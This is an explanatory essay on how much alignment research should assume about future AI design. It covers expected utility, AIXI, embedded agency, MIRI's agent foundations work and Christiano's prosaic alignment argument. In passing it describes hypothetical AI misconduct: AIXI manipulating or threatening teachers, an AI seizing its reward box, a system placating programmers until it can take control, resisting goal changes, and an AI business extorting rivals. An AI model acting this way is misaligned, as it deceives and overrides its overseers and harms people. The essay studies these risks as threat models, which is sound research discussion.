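# How much alignment theory needs to assume about the design of future AI

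## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Engineers can work on this for a spam filter or a chess program by watching what it gets wrong and fixing it. Alignment theory is mostly about a harder case, a system that is more capable than the people who built it and might hide its faults or resist correction. Researchers who worry about that case want the theory before the system exists, because the first serious failure could be impossible to fix. They therefore have to assume something about a system no one has seen.

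Alignment researchers disagree about how much to assume about the design of future AI. Some assume only that the system will pursue its goals well. Agent foundations, which studies goal-directed systems in general, mathematically and philosophically, to help with alignment, usually starts from this assumption. Other researchers start from the language models people use today and run experiments on them. Many intermediate positions are possible.

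A theorist can make assumptions about a future AI system's architecture or about its internals. Architecture means the system's general design. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is one architecture, and a program that explicitly searches through possible moves is another. Internals means the computation a particular system carries out, including its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Two transformers with the same architecture can have very different internals if one has learned to translate Finnish and the other to write code, so a theorist could know a future system's architecture and still know little about its internals.

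### Expected utility

The most modest assumption concerns only the system's choices, and the usual version is that it maximises expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

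Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ measures how much the agent prefers that outcome. Suppose a system can either get a utility of 4 for certain or take a gamble with an equal chance of 10 or 0. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is more than 4, so the system takes the gamble.

The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. If the prize is worth 7 instead of 10, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but the gamble's score drops to 3.5, below the certain 4. (Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes no choice.) An expected utility maximiser is a system that always picks the action with the highest score by this formula, using one fixed set of utilities. If the utilities could change with every decision, any behaviour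 would qualify.

Three different machines could all take the gamble. The first is a lookup table with a row that reads "certain 4 against half a chance of 10: gamble". Whoever filled in the row did the arithmetic, and the table does none. The second is a search program that lists the actions and their possible outcomes, multiplies each outcome by its probability, adds the results for each action, and compares 5 with 4. The third is a neural network that its developers trained on thousands of such choices until its answers were right. It may compute the average, or it may have learned a simpler rule, "gamble if the prize is more than double the sure thing", which gives the right answer for every half-chance gamble of this kind. If the chance of winning 10 falls to 30%, the average is only 3, so a network that maximises the average takes the certain 4, while one that follows the simpler rule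 still gambles.

Under the original choice, all three machines fit the definition equally well, because the formula places no condition on internals. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, provides standard terms for distinguishing an agent's behavior from its internals. The agent function is the complete mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action, and the agent program physically implements that mapping. An experimenter could in principle recover the function by trying every possible sequence of inputs, but would still not know the program.

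Practical limits exclude some programs. A full lookup table for chess would need at least $10^{150}$ entries, according to lecture slides from Drake University, so nobody will ever build one. Any real system that plays well must compress the table somehow, but there are many ways to do that.

Saying that a system searches for ways to maximise something is a much stronger claim than saying that its choices maximise something, though the two are easily confused. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) uses the word "optimizer" only for a system that internally runs a search over possibilities. By that definition, the paper's example of a bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle very effectively but the people who designed it did the searching.

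The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three uses of expected utility theory: as an account of how people should choose, as an account of how they do choose, and as a tool that predicts choices correctly even if it gets the psychology wrong. Alignment theorists who assume that a future AI will be an expected utility maximiser mostly need the third use, because they want to predict what a capable system will do without knowing how it works. For human beings, the predictions fail in many real situations. The main reason to expect them to work better for machines is a family of coherence arguments. According to these arguments, a system that is not an expected utility maximiser can be led into sure losses, so capable systems will become expected utility maximisers.

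### AIXI

Expected utility theory doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, supplies them. It is the standard example of an ideal agent, a mathematical model of perfect decision-making that ignores the limits of computation. AIXI repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward. Because it isn't told which world it is in, it assigns a probability to every computable world, giving simpler worlds more weight. It then chooses the actions that bring the most reward on average across all of them.

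Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define AIXI as the best policy under a weighted mixture of environments. When utility is simply total reward, that comes to

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

A policy $\pi$ is a complete rule for acting. The sum runs over all computable environments $\nu$ (strictly, a slightly wider class, those a program can approximate from below). $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the policy's expected reward in environment $\nu$, usually with later rewards counting for less. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 23 bits to describe starts with one eighth the weight of one that takes 20. AIXI learns by discarding programs whose predictions contradict what it observes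 and redistributing the weight among the rest.

No computer can run AIXI, because the sum in its definition covers infinitely many programs and no general procedure can determine in advance which of them will keep producing output. A machine could at most generate a series of guesses that eventually settles, without being able to tell when it has settled. Hutter (2012) accepts this in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* and describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. Computable approximations exist, and one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Those are small games, and AIXI is useful to alignment theory for other reasons.

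AIXI is useful because its formula determines everything it does, so a question like "would it manipulate its teachers?" becomes, in principle, a mathematical one. Hutter raises this question and answers briefly that AIXI would manipulate or threaten a teacher to get more reward. Wyeth and Hutter consider it arguable that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give it. Following such an argument doesn't require examining AIXI's internal workings, because it has none beyond the formula. Whether the conclusion applies to a machine that someone could build is a separate question.

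### From ideal agents to the machines people build

One obstacle to carrying it over is that AIXI is not part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problem, illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy acts in the real world. She is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about and smaller than it. She can't store a full model of the world, has no clean boundary between herself and everything else, and is made of parts that the world can damage or that she can rebuild.

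Even the expected utility formula can fail for Emmy. One common reading of $P_A(o)$ is the probability that the agent does $A$ and gets $o$, divided by the probability that it does $A$. If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain she won't do $A$, the denominator is zero and $A$ has no expected utility. She then can't cite its expected utility as her reason for rejecting it.

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that in such a world, any theorem that assumes the true environment is on the agent's list no longer applies. Some of this can be repaired. There is a limit to how much less accurate AIXI's predictions can be than those of any given computable predictor, even if the world itself is not computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness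 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains both positive and negative results on a variant that treats its own actions as part of what it predicts. *Embedded Agency* raises the more basic objection that AIXI defines rationality in terms of an agent far bigger than the world it has to learn about, and no real agent is in that position.

Today's language models are very different from both pictures. Developers train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. To use the model as an agent, they run it in a loop with ordinary software. The software carries out the commands in the model's output, such as opening a file or running a program, adds the results to the model's input, and calls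 the model again until the task is done.

Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so a developer can know its architecture exactly but understand only parts of its internals. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that the fastest route to more powerful systems probably won't reveal much about how they work.

That gives four levels of assumption, meaning four answers to how much a theory takes for granted about the system:

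1. Ideal agent: this covers any architecture whose choices come close to perfect decision-making, and leaves out every difficulty that comes from being finite or from being part of the world.
2. Embedded agent: this covers any goal-directed system that someone could physically build, and excludes AIXI along with any argument that needs unlimited computing power.
3. Neural network: this covers anything that training produces by adjusting weights, including network designs nobody has tried yet, and excludes programs whose workings a person wrote out line by line.
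4. Present-day model: this covers the language models now in use and successors that closely resemble them, and excludes systems whose architecture or training differs enough to change what experimenters measured.

The levels are ordered only by how much each requires a theorist to assume about the system's design. The ideal agent has unlimited computing power, which is a huge assumption and false for every machine that will ever exist. It still comes first because a theorist who uses it takes no position on how the system is built.

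Some problems appear only further down the list. We don't need to ask how AIXI got its goal, because the goal is a term in its formula, but we do need to ask this about a trained network. Training may produce a network that itself runs a search, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* discusses what the objective of that search would be and how developers could align it with the objective they trained for.

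### Robustness and tractability

A theory is robust if it stays valid when AI systems change, and tractable if researchers can make real progress on it with the methods and time they have. Each added assumption makes a theory more tractable, because it gives researchers more to prove things from and more to test on existing machines. It also makes the theory less robust, because the assumption may turn out to be false for the systems that eventually matter, in which case any engineering advice based on it may fail too.

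Experiments on current models may rely on details that future AI won't share. Agent foundations assumes almost nothing about a system's design, but it is hard to see how a method for aligning a system could depend on so little. One proposed middle ground is to assume a trained neural network but no particular model.

The disagreement depends on how likely a theory is to apply to future AI and how likely research on it is to yield a usable method. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a very general theory would apply in 90% of the ways AI might develop, and research on it has a 5% chance of yielding a usable method. Its overall chance of helping is 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%. If a more detailed theory would apply in only 30% of futures, but research on it has a 30% chance of yielding a method, its overall chance of helping is 9%. That is twice as high, even though the detailed theory is irrelevant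 in most futures.

Different numbers reverse the ranking. If the detailed theory applies in 10% of futures rather than 30%, its overall chance of success falls from 9% to 3%, below the general theory's 4.5%. The two are equal when the detailed theory applies in 15% of futures. The general theory also has the better chance if the detailed theory stays at 9% but the general theory's chance of yielding a method rises from 5% to 12%, which brings its overall chance to 10.8%. No one has measured any of these quantities, so people who agree about the trade-off can still recommend opposite research programmes.

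The multiplication is also doubtful because it counts all futures as equally in need of a theory. If there are 100 equally likely futures, engineers might manage by ordinary trial and error in 40 of them. The general theory applies in 90 futures, including all of those 40, so it could make a difference in 50, and a 5% chance of doing so in each gives 2.5% overall. The detailed theory applies in 30. If future systems that resemble today's are also the ones that trial and error can handle, perhaps 25 of those 30 futures don't need the theory. A 30% chance in each of the remaining five gives 1.5% overall. The detailed theory is now clearly worse than the general one, where before it was twice as good, even though the original four numbers are the same.

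## The case for assuming almost nothing about the system

The fullest case for assuming so little comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong. MIRI turned to alignment around 2003 and made agent foundations its main work in 2013.

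Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's research programme and four tests for choosing problems. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for progress now. It had to be uncrowded, which ruled out program verification because plenty of people already worked on it, though they thought it crucial. It had to be focused, so that a solution would help specifically with aligned systems, not just intelligent ones. Finally, it had to be something people couldn't safely hand over to an AI. An automated engineer with poor eyesight could still do good work on computer vision, but nobody should ask an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove those reasons.

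The programme is general largely because of the first test. Most of the work of aligning a smarter-than-human system can't begin without a working design for one, but researchers can study problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. Soares and Fallenstein listed questions such as how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to check, and how it can trust the reasoning of an agent more intelligent than itself. They expected answers to help whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred.

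They also wanted more than successful tests, and cited a 2002 experiment to show why. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies its best designs, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. In one solution, the algorithm turned the tracks of the circuit board into a radio receiver, which picked up and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Without that computer, the circuit would have failed. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this, because nobody would have thought to simulate the radio.

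Soares and Fallenstein asked for a formal understanding of why a system should behave well outside the test environment. They divided this into a precise statement of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why a particular, practical system should solve it. Only the explanation has to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist. The problem statement needs few assumptions about the machine, so they thought theorists could start on it in 2014. But it is at most half of the job, and someone would still have to explain why a real machine should solve the problem, possibly under time pressure.

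### The diamond problem

Soares defended this choice of problems for a wider audience in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He identifies problems by imagining a much easier version of the task and looking for the parts that nobody would know how to do even then. If computing power were unlimited and the goal were too simple to argue about, any problems that remained could not be due to slow computers or the complexity of human values.

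In his example, a programmer has to decide what program to write for a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories. The programmer wants the universe to contain as much diamond as possible, and doesn't care how the machine makes it or what it takes apart to get the carbon. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

A system that maximizes diamond would have to build a model of the world from its observations, use the model to predict the outcomes of various plans, rank those outcomes by how much diamond they contain, and carry out the best plan.

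For the modelling step, the machine could treat programs as hypotheses about the world and discard those that predict its observations wrongly, as AIXI does. But it only gets the surviving programs' predicted sensor readings and can't see how they represent the world. Suppose two of them predict the same camera images equally well. One stores a list of atoms and their positions, and the other stores the values of quantum fields across space. Neither labels its variables. An instruction to count carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours refers to nothing in either program, and if someone translated it into the first program's variables, that translation would find no atoms in the second.

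Learning makes this worse, because the machine might start with a model made of atoms and later discover protons, neutrons and electrons. It then has to keep pursuing the same goal even though its most basic description of the world no longer includes atoms. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "ontology identification" for the general problem of taking a goal stated in terms of certain objects and finding those objects in the world-model.

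Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by giving the machine a score to maximise. If the score comes out of an indestructible box, the machine never needs to look inside its hypotheses. It can use each one to predict the score a plan would produce, then choose the plan with the highest weighted average. If the box is destructible, the best plan very likely involves opening it and fixing the score at its maximum. A supervisor who presses a button to reward diamond-making has the same difficulty, because the machine is then trying to get the button pressed.

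Soares divided the open problems of AI into those we could solve by brute force with enough computing power and those we couldn't solve even then. He put image recognition and question answering in the first group, and deep learning has been very good at making such problems practical. MIRI worked on the second group, which includes the diamond problem. He acknowledged that it was controversial to claim that solutions to these problems would help engineers build safer systems regardless of their architecture. The claim is plausible for the diamond problem, at least as a statement of what needs solving, because a diamond-maker of any design needs some connection between its goal and its changing picture of the world. It is much less clear whether one solution would fit every design.

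The essay does make some assumptions. It concentrates on software built from scratch and sets aside brain emulations, computer simulations of particular brains. One reason was that Soares expected any highly reliable AI to need at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency. He granted that the first superintelligent systems might well not be software that people had designed. He also admitted in a note that modelling, predicting and ranking are not cleanly separate in practice, since a sensible agent doesn't waste time predicting the details of obviously bad plans. But he thought a system that did nothing like these three things would have a hard time steering the future.

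### Unbounded analysis and chess

This general approach is called unbounded analysis, and its standard precedent is chess. Researchers first work out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, then ask how to solve it in practice.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. He correctly concluded that someone was hiding inside it. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, doesn't follow necessarily from what came before, and because a machine can't predict what its opponent will do.

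Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess described a program that would play perfectly. The program would list every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ended in a win, a loss or a draw. (The rules on draws keep the tree of possibilities finite.) It would then work backwards from the endings to find the best move. No computer could finish this search, so Shannon also described a practical version that searches a smaller tree and then estimates who is winning, for example by counting the pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, after researchers had developed several more ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches of the tree that can't affect the choice of move.

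*Unbounded analysis* concludes from this history that anyone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power can't solve it with less. Poe was missing the idea of a search tree, so a faster machine wouldn't have helped him. MIRI thought alignment researchers were in the same position.

As the article acknowledges, the method's main weakness is that nobody can run the code, so mistakes can go unnoticed. A theorist might write a paper about "the ideal goodness of a chess move", represent it with a Greek letter, and never say how to compute it. A theorist might also assume the difficulty away. Suppose we want to know how an agent could build a successor and be confident that it will keep the same goals. If we let the agent simulate the successor exactly, the problem becomes trivial, but only because the successor must then be smaller than the agent. The interesting case is a successor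 that is at least as capable as the agent.

Unbounded analysis is also unhelpful when people aren't confused. Engineers have working code for robot cars, so a paper on how to steer one with infinite computing power would be pointless. Unbounded analysis of alignment would be pointless too if current training methods needed only a few adjustments to produce a safe superintelligence. The chess analogy doesn't show whether they do. If someone already suspects that a basic idea is missing, the analogy helps them see what finding it might be like, but it gives everyone else little reason to suspect this.

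MIRI's willingness to study unrealistic systems also explains its work on proof-based agents, which choose an action by searching for formal proofs about what would happen if they took it. MIRI's researchers used these agents mainly because they could prove theorems about them, and hoped the lessons would hold for agents of any kind. Outsiders often mistook this work for a prediction that advanced AI would run on formal logic.

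### Why not experiment on the systems we have?

Soares and Fallenstein thought that tests on real machines couldn't replace theorems about imaginary ones, partly because a weak system may behave well only because it is weak. Programmers can switch off a present-day system and edit it. A much more capable one might acquire other hardware or create other agents. By default, it would also have a reason to resist changes to its goals, a problem that MIRI treated separately in a 2015 paper on corrigibility. If training punishes such a system for trying to take control, it might learn to placate its programmers until it can succeed.

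In 2022 Soares named a related fear the "sharp left turn". He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would start to generalise far beyond its training, into fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that whatever had made it behave well until then would not. Good reasoning works in many fields, and bad reasoning produces errors that a system can learn from, but no similar feedback corrects a system whose goals are slightly wrong. The usual analogy is human evolution. As Soares and Fallenstein pointed out in 2014, people who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it led to reproduction don't conclude that contraception is wrong. Before contraception existed, an observer would have had trouble telling whether people wanted sex or descendants.

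The analogy is only one example, and AI developers can test their systems during development, which natural selection could not do. In a comment on Soares's essay, Jacob Cannell suggested testing a population of childlike AIs for safety long before superintelligence, then developing the safest designs further as the systems grew more intelligent. That could work if dangerous behaviour appears gradually. It would fail if the AIs' good behaviour depended on their being childlike, so the plan's success depends heavily on how abruptly AI systems change as they improve.

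A more recent argument against experiments is that they answer the wrong question. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, finds it hard even to think how an experiment would be relevant to his work. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to see what it does would be too dangerous. Existing models, he wrote, don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He also thinks researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what follows from them. More data wouldn't help with that, just as it wouldn't help a mathematician decide whether a conjecture follows from the axioms. (He has no objection to experiments in other areas of AI safety, such as research on how existing models work.)

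Readers of the essay objected that humans and current AI models are both partly agent-like and can be studied now. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, they asked, why expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI, which may also be only partly agent-like? One critic added that how much real systems behave like agents at all is an empirical question, and perhaps the most important one.

Altair replied that by "experiments" he hadn't meant every way of checking ideas against reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic, but after more than three years he doesn't yet have a theory whose claims are strong enough to test. When he does, he wants it to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

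This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up much of the original claim. If the finished theory should make predictions about current systems, then those systems display at least some of what the theory is about, and studying them earlier might prevent years of work on the wrong mathematics. Altair was also writing about the models of 2025, and his claim gets harder to maintain as companies build systems that pursue goals over longer periods.

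### The historical precedents

If experiments can't guide the work, we need another reason to expect progress. *MIRI's Approach* relies on history. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before there were modern computers. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its foundations after centuries of mathematicians reasoning themselves into paradoxes. Shannon did something similar for chess. Soares concluded that people are bad at predicting technology over the long term but fairly good at building theoretical foundations decades in advance, with enough effort.

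The obvious objection is that we remember Turing and Kolmogorov because they succeeded. One of Altair's critics argued that the vast majority of pure mathematics, however elegant, will never have a practical use, and that computation may be unusually easy to capture in a simple definition. Other concepts that seem clear have proved hard to formalize, and agency could be one of them.

Another commenter replied that most experiments fail too, which doesn't show that experimenting is hopeless. The value of the successes also matters, and a large share of scientific progress has come from ideas that people first reached by thinking, as Einstein did with his thought experiments about simultaneity. The critic answered that failed experiments are useful because they eliminate bad theories, while a theorist who never tests anything can go on proving correct theorems about the wrong subject indefinitely.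 That risk is real, but it only shows that theories need testing eventually, which Altair accepts.

The individual precedents are also weaker than they look. Altair wrote that Turing studied computation to build better computers. Commenters replied that Turing was trying to answer David Hilbert's question in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement, and that he worked on actual machines only later. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. Turing's theory still came before the machines, but if the commenters are right, he wasn't deliberately laying foundations for them. Kolmogorov did set out to find foundations for probability, but the subject had taken centuries to get them, which is discouraging for anyone with a deadline. And Shannon started with a game whose rules everyone knew, whereas a large part of the alignment problem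 is defining success.

So the precedents show that this kind of research can succeed. They don't tell us how often it does, or how long it takes.

### Hidden assumptions

A different objection is that agent foundations assumed more about AI than it appeared to. Much of the work from before language models assumes that an AI's decision process is separate from its world-model, so that an engineer could in principle connect it to a different world-model. It also assumes that the decision process is far simpler than the world-model, simple enough for people to understand, and that it will get closer to a theoretical ideal as AI becomes more powerful.

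Language models don't fit this description. A single network both stores what the model knows and determines what it does, and nobody knows how to isolate the part that determines what it does. The model also learned concepts like "hypothesis" and "cause" in training, and they are as hard to isolate as anything else it learned. Larger models haven't turned out to contain a short decision rule that researchers can write down, either.

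Soares came close to discussing this in 2015, when Cannell told him that AI was becoming a field of approximations, like computer graphics, in which people judge new techniques by experiment because the systems are too complicated for formal analysis. Soares answered that the builders of expert systems, which reasoned from large sets of hand-written rules, could have said the same in the 1970s, before Judea Pearl and others worked out a general theory of reasoning with probabilities that replaced a whole class of improvised solutions. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now displacing them almost everywhere.

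Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make an AI that builds a multi-level model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain how to set up such a system and why it works. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say that they didn't know either and had just trained a big neural net for a long time. The second answer is much closer to the truth for today's language models.

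This counts against Soares's expectations about how people would build capable AI. His warning about the danger still holds, because he and Fallenstein had already written in 2014 that people might reach superintelligence with methods they didn't understand, and that they probably couldn't align such a system. If anything, language models make the warning more relevant. But they weaken the hope that builders would use the theory, since companies can evidently make very capable systems without it.

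The objection affects some problems more than others. Ontology identification doesn't obviously need a separate decision process. Even without one, we would want to know which part of a trained network represents diamond, and whether the network will keep pursuing the same thing after it learns more physics. But another commenter on Soares's essay thought that assuming unlimited computing power had distorted even this problem. AIXI can look for one true model of the world and derive everything from it. A real system will have many models and switch between them, using the detailed ones only when the extra precision is worth the extra computation. The practical problem is then to keep a concept such as carbon connected across all of them. He expected ordinary machine learning research to solve this, because any general AI would need the solution. If he is right, the problem doesn't meet MIRI's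 own criterion that a problem be uncrowded.

Soares replied to Cannell that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because you can always leave it unused. That is true, but a theorist who assumes extra power can still end up studying a difficulty that no real machine would have.

Defenders can also say that a theory may describe what a system does without matching its internal parts, a distinction Cole Wyeth has drawn between modelling and implementation. On this view, it matters little that language models have no separable decision process, as long as capable systems behave more and more like the ideal. To show that they do, defenders need the coherence arguments to be sound.

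### How the theory might help

The damage also depends on how we expect the theory to be useful. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found four different views on this, which people on both sides had often confused with one another.

The most modest argument is that the research may be incidentally useful. Research on decision theory, for example, might show some ways an AI with a flawed decision procedure could fail. This argument is easy to defend because it doesn't require the research to matter more than other alignment work, but for the same reason it doesn't help anyone decide what to fund. Wei Dai, who has defended decision theory on these grounds, has also worried that such research could speed up AI capabilities more than alignment, and he gave this as a reason for stopping his own.

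MIRI's researchers have mostly argued for deconfusion, which means becoming less confused about basic concepts such as agency. They think this would make it easier to notice and fix problems in whatever system people end up with, even if it doesn't produce a precise theory. They compare working without it to trying to reach the Moon without calculus. Critics reply that machine learning research also reduces confusion, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that there are too many steps between an imprecise theory and a real system for the theory to help much.

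The other two answers do require a precise theory. Precise specification means a theory exact enough to build a capable agent from the ground up and understand how it works. Prediction means a theory that can tell us roughly what any agent will do, including one whose workings nobody understands. If $P(x)$ means that we can satisfactorily understand and predict how an AI system $x$ will act, the first needs a theory that makes $P(x)$ true for at least one advanced system, and the second needs one that makes it true for all of them:

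$$\text{specification: } \exists x\, P(x) \qquad\qquad \text{prediction: } \forall x\, P(x)$$

Some critics doubt that such a theory exists. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy. Others doubt that such a theory would be useful. Daniel Dewey, who assessed MIRI's work for the funder Open Philanthropy, noted that AIXI, which is very similar to what MIRI was looking for, doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

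Language models are a problem for both answers. Precise specification now requires a developer to give up a method that works and build something different, or at least to wait for the theory. Prediction would be useful even if no developer cooperated, but the theory would have to cover systems that lack the tidy structure it first assumed. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made the case for prediction, although John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations elsewhere, does. Deconfusion is affected least, largely because its proponents promise few specific results.

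### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI no longer treats this research as its main hope. In 2017 it moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy alignment research, which Soares wrote in December 2020 had "largely failed". MIRI scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public communication and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). It kept its agent foundations team at the same size for a while, until the team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently.

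MIRI said it changed strategy because its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research anywhere would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate for when AI would reach general human-level ability was nine years away. MIRI also said that alignment research, including its own, had made little progress relative to what was necessary. The public and policymakers had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported more hope than before in an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

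MIRI complained that most of the field was working on things unrelated to the central difficulties, or assuming those difficulties away. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to increase it. Neither view implies that agent foundations had assumed too little about AI, or that experiments on current models would have done better. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities and wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, with more empirical work.

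The decision is still evidence about tractability, and it comes from people who had good reason to want the programme to succeed. The evidence is limited because MIRI had only three researchers in 2015, and a group that small could easily fail to solve a solvable problem in ten years. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation. When MIRI (2024) announced the team's departure, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted to halt AI development wouldn't support the research that the halt was supposed to make time for. Someone from MIRI answered that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it.

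## The case for starting from today's machine learning

Paul Christiano argued for a different priority in a 2016 essay, long before MIRI's agent foundations team left. He thought the largest focus of alignment research should probably be aligning "prosaic" AI, meaning AI as capable as humans that people might build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They would use existing methods, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, with more computing power and better engineering.

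### Prosaic AI

The argument depends on prosaic AI being reasonably likely. Christiano put the chance above 10%, because learning algorithms with enough data and computing power had worked surprisingly well compared with approaches that required researchers to understand thinking. That estimate now looks cautious, since the strongest AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks. He was less accurate about how they would be trained. He expected reinforcement learning to be the main method, but language models learn a great deal by predicting text before reinforcement learning begins.

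Christiano also claimed that nobody would know how to align such a system. Reinforcement learning needs a score that a computer can calculate, and we can't write one that captures what people want. He imagined a business run entirely by software that learns to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper goods, but also manipulate governments and extort its rivals, and its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its hardware and score. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later objected that rewards shape how a system thinks and needn't become what it wants, so well-chosen rewards might produce a system that carries out human wishes. Christiano agreed that a system trained this way might not be trying to get reward, but answered that we still don't know which rewards to choose.

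In his view, waiting until advanced AI is built wouldn't help much. Existing alignment proposals depended only weakly on details such as the architecture, so researchers could look for an approach that works whatever the details turn out to be. Even if every possible design needed a completely different approach, not knowing the design would reduce productivity by a limited factor. A researcher can work on the most likely design, which has some probability $p$ of being the right one. Someone who knew the design in advance would always work on the right one, and so would be at most $1/p$ times as productive, or four times if $p$ is 25%. This limit is reassuring only if some known design is fairly likely. If advanced AI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, $p$ could be tiny.

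Christiano argued that the work would still be useful if AI turned out not to be prosaic, because whatever people build will probably reuse many of today's techniques, along with the alignment problems they cause. He also thought that researchers make more progress when they work with a concrete model, even if they are sure that at least one big change is coming. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that arrived that soon was also more likely to be prosaic. The argument for the non-prosaic case is more speculative than the rest, because solutions to the old problems might not work on a new architecture even if the problems remain.

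MIRI's researchers thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident of this, because the claim covers every method anyone could ever invent. If it were true, we would badly need to know, because developers couldn't catch up on alignment after building the AI and would have to coordinate to avoid building it. He also had a less demanding idea of success. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thought MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while he only wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when they built them.

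Research that starts from present methods can still seek solutions that will work on future models. Jessica Taylor (2016), then a researcher at MIRI, wanted solutions for machine learning systems to apply to much more capable ones too. She considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system never discovering some fact or never thinking of a particular strategy. A safety test would fail this standard if it worked only because the model hadn't noticed it was being tested.

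### Dewey's assessment of the alternative

The case for prosaic alignment also depends on how promising the alternatives are. Daniel Dewey's 2017 assessment for Open Philanthropy covered one alternative, which MIRI called highly reliable agent design. This part of agent foundations sought a complete and principled description of how an AI should reason and make decisions.

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research, and ended up with a simple one. They argue that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that at some point people may no longer be able to intervene. Developers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes in designing it, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic.

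He accepted much of this, including that AIXI and similar models were unsatisfying, that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should worry if they have no description of an AI that makes them confident in it. He also thought basic science had an outstanding record of finding important truths that would have been hard to predict, citing Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing as examples.

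He mainly doubted that this basic science would apply to early advanced AI, and put the chance that it would at about 25%. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Researchers might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of an ideal reasoner, but the two frameworks could differ so much that the description wouldn't help anyone understand the network or see how it might fail.

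He also saw the fact that few AI researchers championed the research as evidence against it. He admitted this evidence was imperfect, because he thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

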